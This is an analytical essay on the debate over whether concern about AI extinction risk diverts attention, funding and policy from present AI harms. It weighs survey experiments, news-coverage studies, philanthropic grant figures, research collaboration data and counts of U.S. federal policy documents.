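Some critics object to extinction talk because of whom it leaves out. In *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and four co-authors write that much of the alarm comes from technology executives, who have a financial conflict of interest, and from longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They add that neither group is representative of humanity. If future people outnumber the living by millions to one, almost any harm to a minority today looks small beside a slight reduction in the risk of extinction. Jecker and colleagues fear that such reasoning can excuse sacrificing people who are already disadvantaged.

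Whittaker put the same point more sharply. After Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, Whittaker replied that the harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers, and that he meant they were not existential to him. According to Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*, she has since used "existential" for a different kind of danger, warning that AI agents endanger private communication.

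Häggström answers that the case for AI safety does not depend on people who may live millions of years from now. If the danger is real, it threatens everyone alive, including the people Whittaker has in mind. He used to rely on longtermist arguments, but now thinks AI safety researchers should use them less in public debate, because they are roundabout and may make the matter seem less urgent. He also points out that Hinton, when comparing the two dangers, said people must urgently confront bias and discrimination.

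This is a good answer about the danger itself, and the victims in Russell's cancer example are also people living at the time. But it doesn't address who decides how much precaution is enough, or who pays for it. Jecker and colleagues have a stronger argument on those questions, and they don't use it to dismiss existential risk. They want people to take that risk seriously alongside present harms, other threats to humanity and the benefits of AI.

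### Present harms that build towards catastrophe

Some writers reject the choice between present harms and catastrophe because they think present harms can lead to catastrophe even without superintelligence. Jecker and colleagues give misinformation as an example, since false claims about the climate reduce support for cutting emissions and conspiracy theories about disease help infections spread. Price and Connelly suggest that if algorithms designed to hook people on their devices are adding to a mental health crisis, society will find every other threat harder to handle. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter cited, said that AI can make dangers such as climate change worse without reaching human-level intelligence.

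On this view, even someone who cared only about human survival would have reason to work on misinformation. The weak point is that the argument depends on three steps. Misinformation has to change what people believe, those beliefs have to change policy, and the policy has to make the difference between a bad outcome and a catastrophe. Evidence that misinformation changes beliefs doesn't show that the later steps would follow. These routes to disaster also differ from the one Russell describes, so blocking them would not keep a superintelligent machine under control. But they weaken the argument that present harms are grounds to dismiss long-term risk, because those harms become a reason to think about catastrophe.

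### Where the two camps cooperate

The two sides had some common ground even in 2023. That summer, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, signed a statement against AI harms with Gebru. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Nelson also cited a working group she belonged to, which held that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both need urgent attention. FAccT, a research conference on fairness and accountability, lists among the signatories Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former doctoral student of Russell's who works on keeping AI under human control.

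Russell has since helped build an institution for both communities, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and became its first president. It held its opening conference in Paris in February 2025, and it promotes research and policy aimed at making AI systems operate both safely and ethically.

Häggström thinks people worried about present harms and people worried about long-term risk are natural allies against a third camp, the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will delay the benefits of AI. But in September 2026, Lennard (2026) still called long-term risk a distraction in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and named data centres and military AI as the neglected harms.

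Two months later the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, which are ordinarily used against present harms. They also cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Whittaker and Gebru had argued that such warnings serve the companies, but the plaintiffs are using them as evidence against the companies.

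## Does attention to existential risk reduce attention to present harms?

If talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, those harms should get less public concern, news coverage, funding, research, or government work.

Whether attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms depends on how much attention those harms would have received otherwise. Suppose grants for work on present harms rise from $10 million to $15 million while alarm about extinction spreads. If they would have reached $20 million without the alarm, it has cost that work $5 million. If they would have reached only $12 million, the alarm has helped. A falling share of attention doesn't prove a loss either, because the total may be growing, as in Häggström's example. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the alarm, so the strength of each kind of evidence depends on how well it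 estimates this.

### Three survey experiments

An experiment estimates the missing figure with a control group. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

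In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject.

Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was capable of causing each one. They came to think that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

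The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the headlines affected ratings of present harms. The adjusted P in brackets is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of present harms | First result | Third experiment |
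|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01), first experiment | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37), second experiment | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051), second experiment | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points suggested distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible. Across all groups in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause present harms.

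These results are evidence against the idea that reading about extinction immediately makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. They don't show what months of such coverage would do. The distraction claim also depends on attention being limited, and rating scales don't capture that limit because a participant can give every danger ten out of ten. The first two experiments included a ranking, which forces a choice, but the article gives effect sizes only for the ratings. And the critics worry mostly about editors, legislators and foundations, whose decisions may not follow public opinion.

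### News coverage and online interest

Newspapers kept covering present harms. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the articles from the United States, 37 per cent covered social, economic or environmental damage, 31 per cent covered malicious use, 20 per cent covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20 per cent covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

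That last category includes stories about losing control of AI, but also stories about chatbots that work badly. Within it, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about catastrophe, and left-leaning ones about unreliable products. The figures suggest that extinction never dominated the news, but they combine almost three years of coverage, so they don't show whether stories about bias became rarer after the warnings of spring 2023.

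*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on an online analysis from late 2023 that compared different periods. Its author looked for signs of distraction in new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants, and the history of environmentalism, and considered each of the five kinds of evidence weak on its own. The analysis now mainly describes the first months after the extinction statement.

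The search data are the most detailed. The author estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for fourteen topics related to AI ethics, holding general interest in AI constant. Ten of the fourteen effects were indistinguishable from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and searches for "copyright" by 0.3.

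The two search terms that gained were parties in the dispute, while the two that lost were subjects. The quarrel may have made the critics better known without interesting people in their concerns, but four small effects can't support much of a theory, and people search for "copyright" for many reasons unconnected with AI. The estimates also assume that no unmeasured event, such as a new product, affected both kinds of search. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss the loss for "AI ethics", because searches for it rose by a full standard deviation after the spring of 2023. On this model, they would have risen slightly more without the alarm about extinction.

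The follower counts have a similar weakness. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all suddenly gained followers around the time existential risk was in the news. But people may follow someone because of their part in an argument, and someone who follows Whittaker is not necessarily paying attention to surveillance.

### Money and researchers

Grants are better evidence than follower counts because they pay for work. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two in August 2023. So funding did not suddenly collapse, at least for these two groups. But foundations can take many months to decide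 on a grant, so August 2023 was early to look for an effect.

In October 2025, ten foundations promised a larger sum, $500 million over five years, for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. The total includes grants from their own budgets as well as from a shared fund, so some of the money may not be new. The first $18 million came in May 2026. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI grants $18 million to advance people-centered AI* lists policy research, journalism and public education about AI among the work funded.

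Money for AI safety has grown faster. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest based partly on estimates, reports that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, will more than double its giving in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had directed a total of $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. The increase was $177 million in six months, while the ten foundations promised an average of $100 million a year.

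Present harms may therefore receive a shrinking share of philanthropic money for AI, but there is little sign that the money for safety was diverted from them. According to the bulletin, the big safety funders other than the OpenAI Foundation are long-standing, and donors newly drawn to the field by AI's prominence have not yet given much. Coefficient Giving funds about a dozen causes, so if its AI grants displace anything, it could as easily be one of the other causes as work on biased software. These figures leave out public research budgets and company spending, where any shift might look quite different.

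Researchers are also a limited resource. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 6,442 relevant papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 dealt only with safety, 2,959 only with ethics and 609 with both. They calculate that 83 per cent of collaborations were within one of the two communities, which makes it less likely that safety grew by recruiting established ethics researchers.

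The separation is less complete than that percentage suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had some work on each side. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety also includes making present systems robust, which need not involve extinction. They describe the distraction argument as one reason for the divide but do not test it. Testing it would require knowing what new researchers would have studied if nobody had been talking about superintelligence.

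### What governments put on their agendas

The best-known evidence for distraction concerns international meetings. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue that the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process prioritized speculative catastrophes. They call the result a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers had documented and the dangers governments were discussing.

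They give good evidence for one side of that gap. They reviewed 167 academic papers and sorted the dangers they found into fourteen categories, according to whether these affect individuals, societies or the natural world. But they did not analyse the two processes' agendas or declarations in this way, so they assert the other side more than they demonstrate it.

The summit's programme gives its critics some support. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with bias and misinformation. Defenders of the summit compare it to environmental diplomacy, in which governments meet about climate change and leave litter to local authorities. The comparison is imperfect,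 because companies sell the same AI models around the world, so bias in one model can affect people in many countries.

Environmentalism was also the last of the five strands in the 2023 analysis. Over the three decades in which climate change became a leading concern, air pollution's share of deaths fell worldwide, though not in poorer countries. It might have fallen faster if climate change had not competed for attention. Environmentalists also have less to disagree about, since few people who worry about air pollution think climate change is imaginary, whereas many in AI ethics think the risk of extinction is.

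National policy fits the distraction claim less well. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that existential fears divert resources and legislators' attention from present harms. When President Biden's AI executive order appeared at the end of that month, she praised its breadth. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference in 2023, although introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one.

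More recently, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. It counted how many mentioned each of 24 risks and how many of those set out detailed measures.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
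| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

AI pursuing its own goals, the risk closest to Russell's concern, appears in about 6 per cent of the documents. If it had displaced present harms in federal policy, we would expect it to appear in more of them. Dangerous capabilities are harder to classify because the category covers abilities such as deception and weapons development, whether a criminal or an uncontrolled machine uses them. Critics are right that federal policymakers have given little attention to jobs, the environment and corporate power, but loss of control has not received much more.

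The count gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and it leaves out general laws, such as those against discrimination, that also apply to AI. A language model did the classifying. MIT's *AI Governance Map* uses the same method and advises readers not to rely on it for one category, "governance failure". Like the news figures, these totals cover the whole period, so they can't show a change after 2023.

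### How would the distraction happen?

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction claim into steps. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, allows companies to frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. These effects then distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

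Swoboda and colleagues' method works best on investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, just as the warnings spread. They point out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, since it attracted investors and alarmed people. They make a similar point about executives, who were influential long before anyone worried about superintelligence. In the tobacco and energy industries, executives used their influence to play risks down.

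Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing on legislation. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They take this as evidence that politicians have not turned away from present harms. But legislators had already spent time passing the bill he vetoed, and that is the kind of diversion the critics have in mind.

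They also make the critics prove more than necessary by combining all four effects in their first premise, when any one of them could cause distraction. People debating policy seldom have causal evidence for every step. Governments restrict gifts to officials, for example, without first measuring how many decisions each gift has changed. Still, it is fair to ask for more evidence of distraction than of extinction, because several years of warnings should have left some trace if they have deprived other work of money or attention.

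Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, people worried about bias might want regulators to concentrate on cleaning up training data, while people worried about extinction might consider that ineffective. Their own position is also relevant, because Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

The experiments can show cause and effect, but they measure opinions. The critics care about what is recorded in budgets, news archives and laws, where there is no control group. A study of legislatures could use such records and still have a comparison group. It would compare the committee time that present harms received before and after a major bill on catastrophic risk, both in states that debated one and in similar states that did not. California in 2024 would be an obvious case.

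Such a study could also measure the kind of interference described in the earlier allocation example, where each unit of effort on long-term risk cancelled a unit of work on present harms. There is no sign of a loss that large in philanthropy. If Longview's $177 million had displaced an equal sum for work on present harms, grants for that work would otherwise have risen by $177 million more than they did, in half a year. But a loss of a few per cent would not show up in any of these figures.
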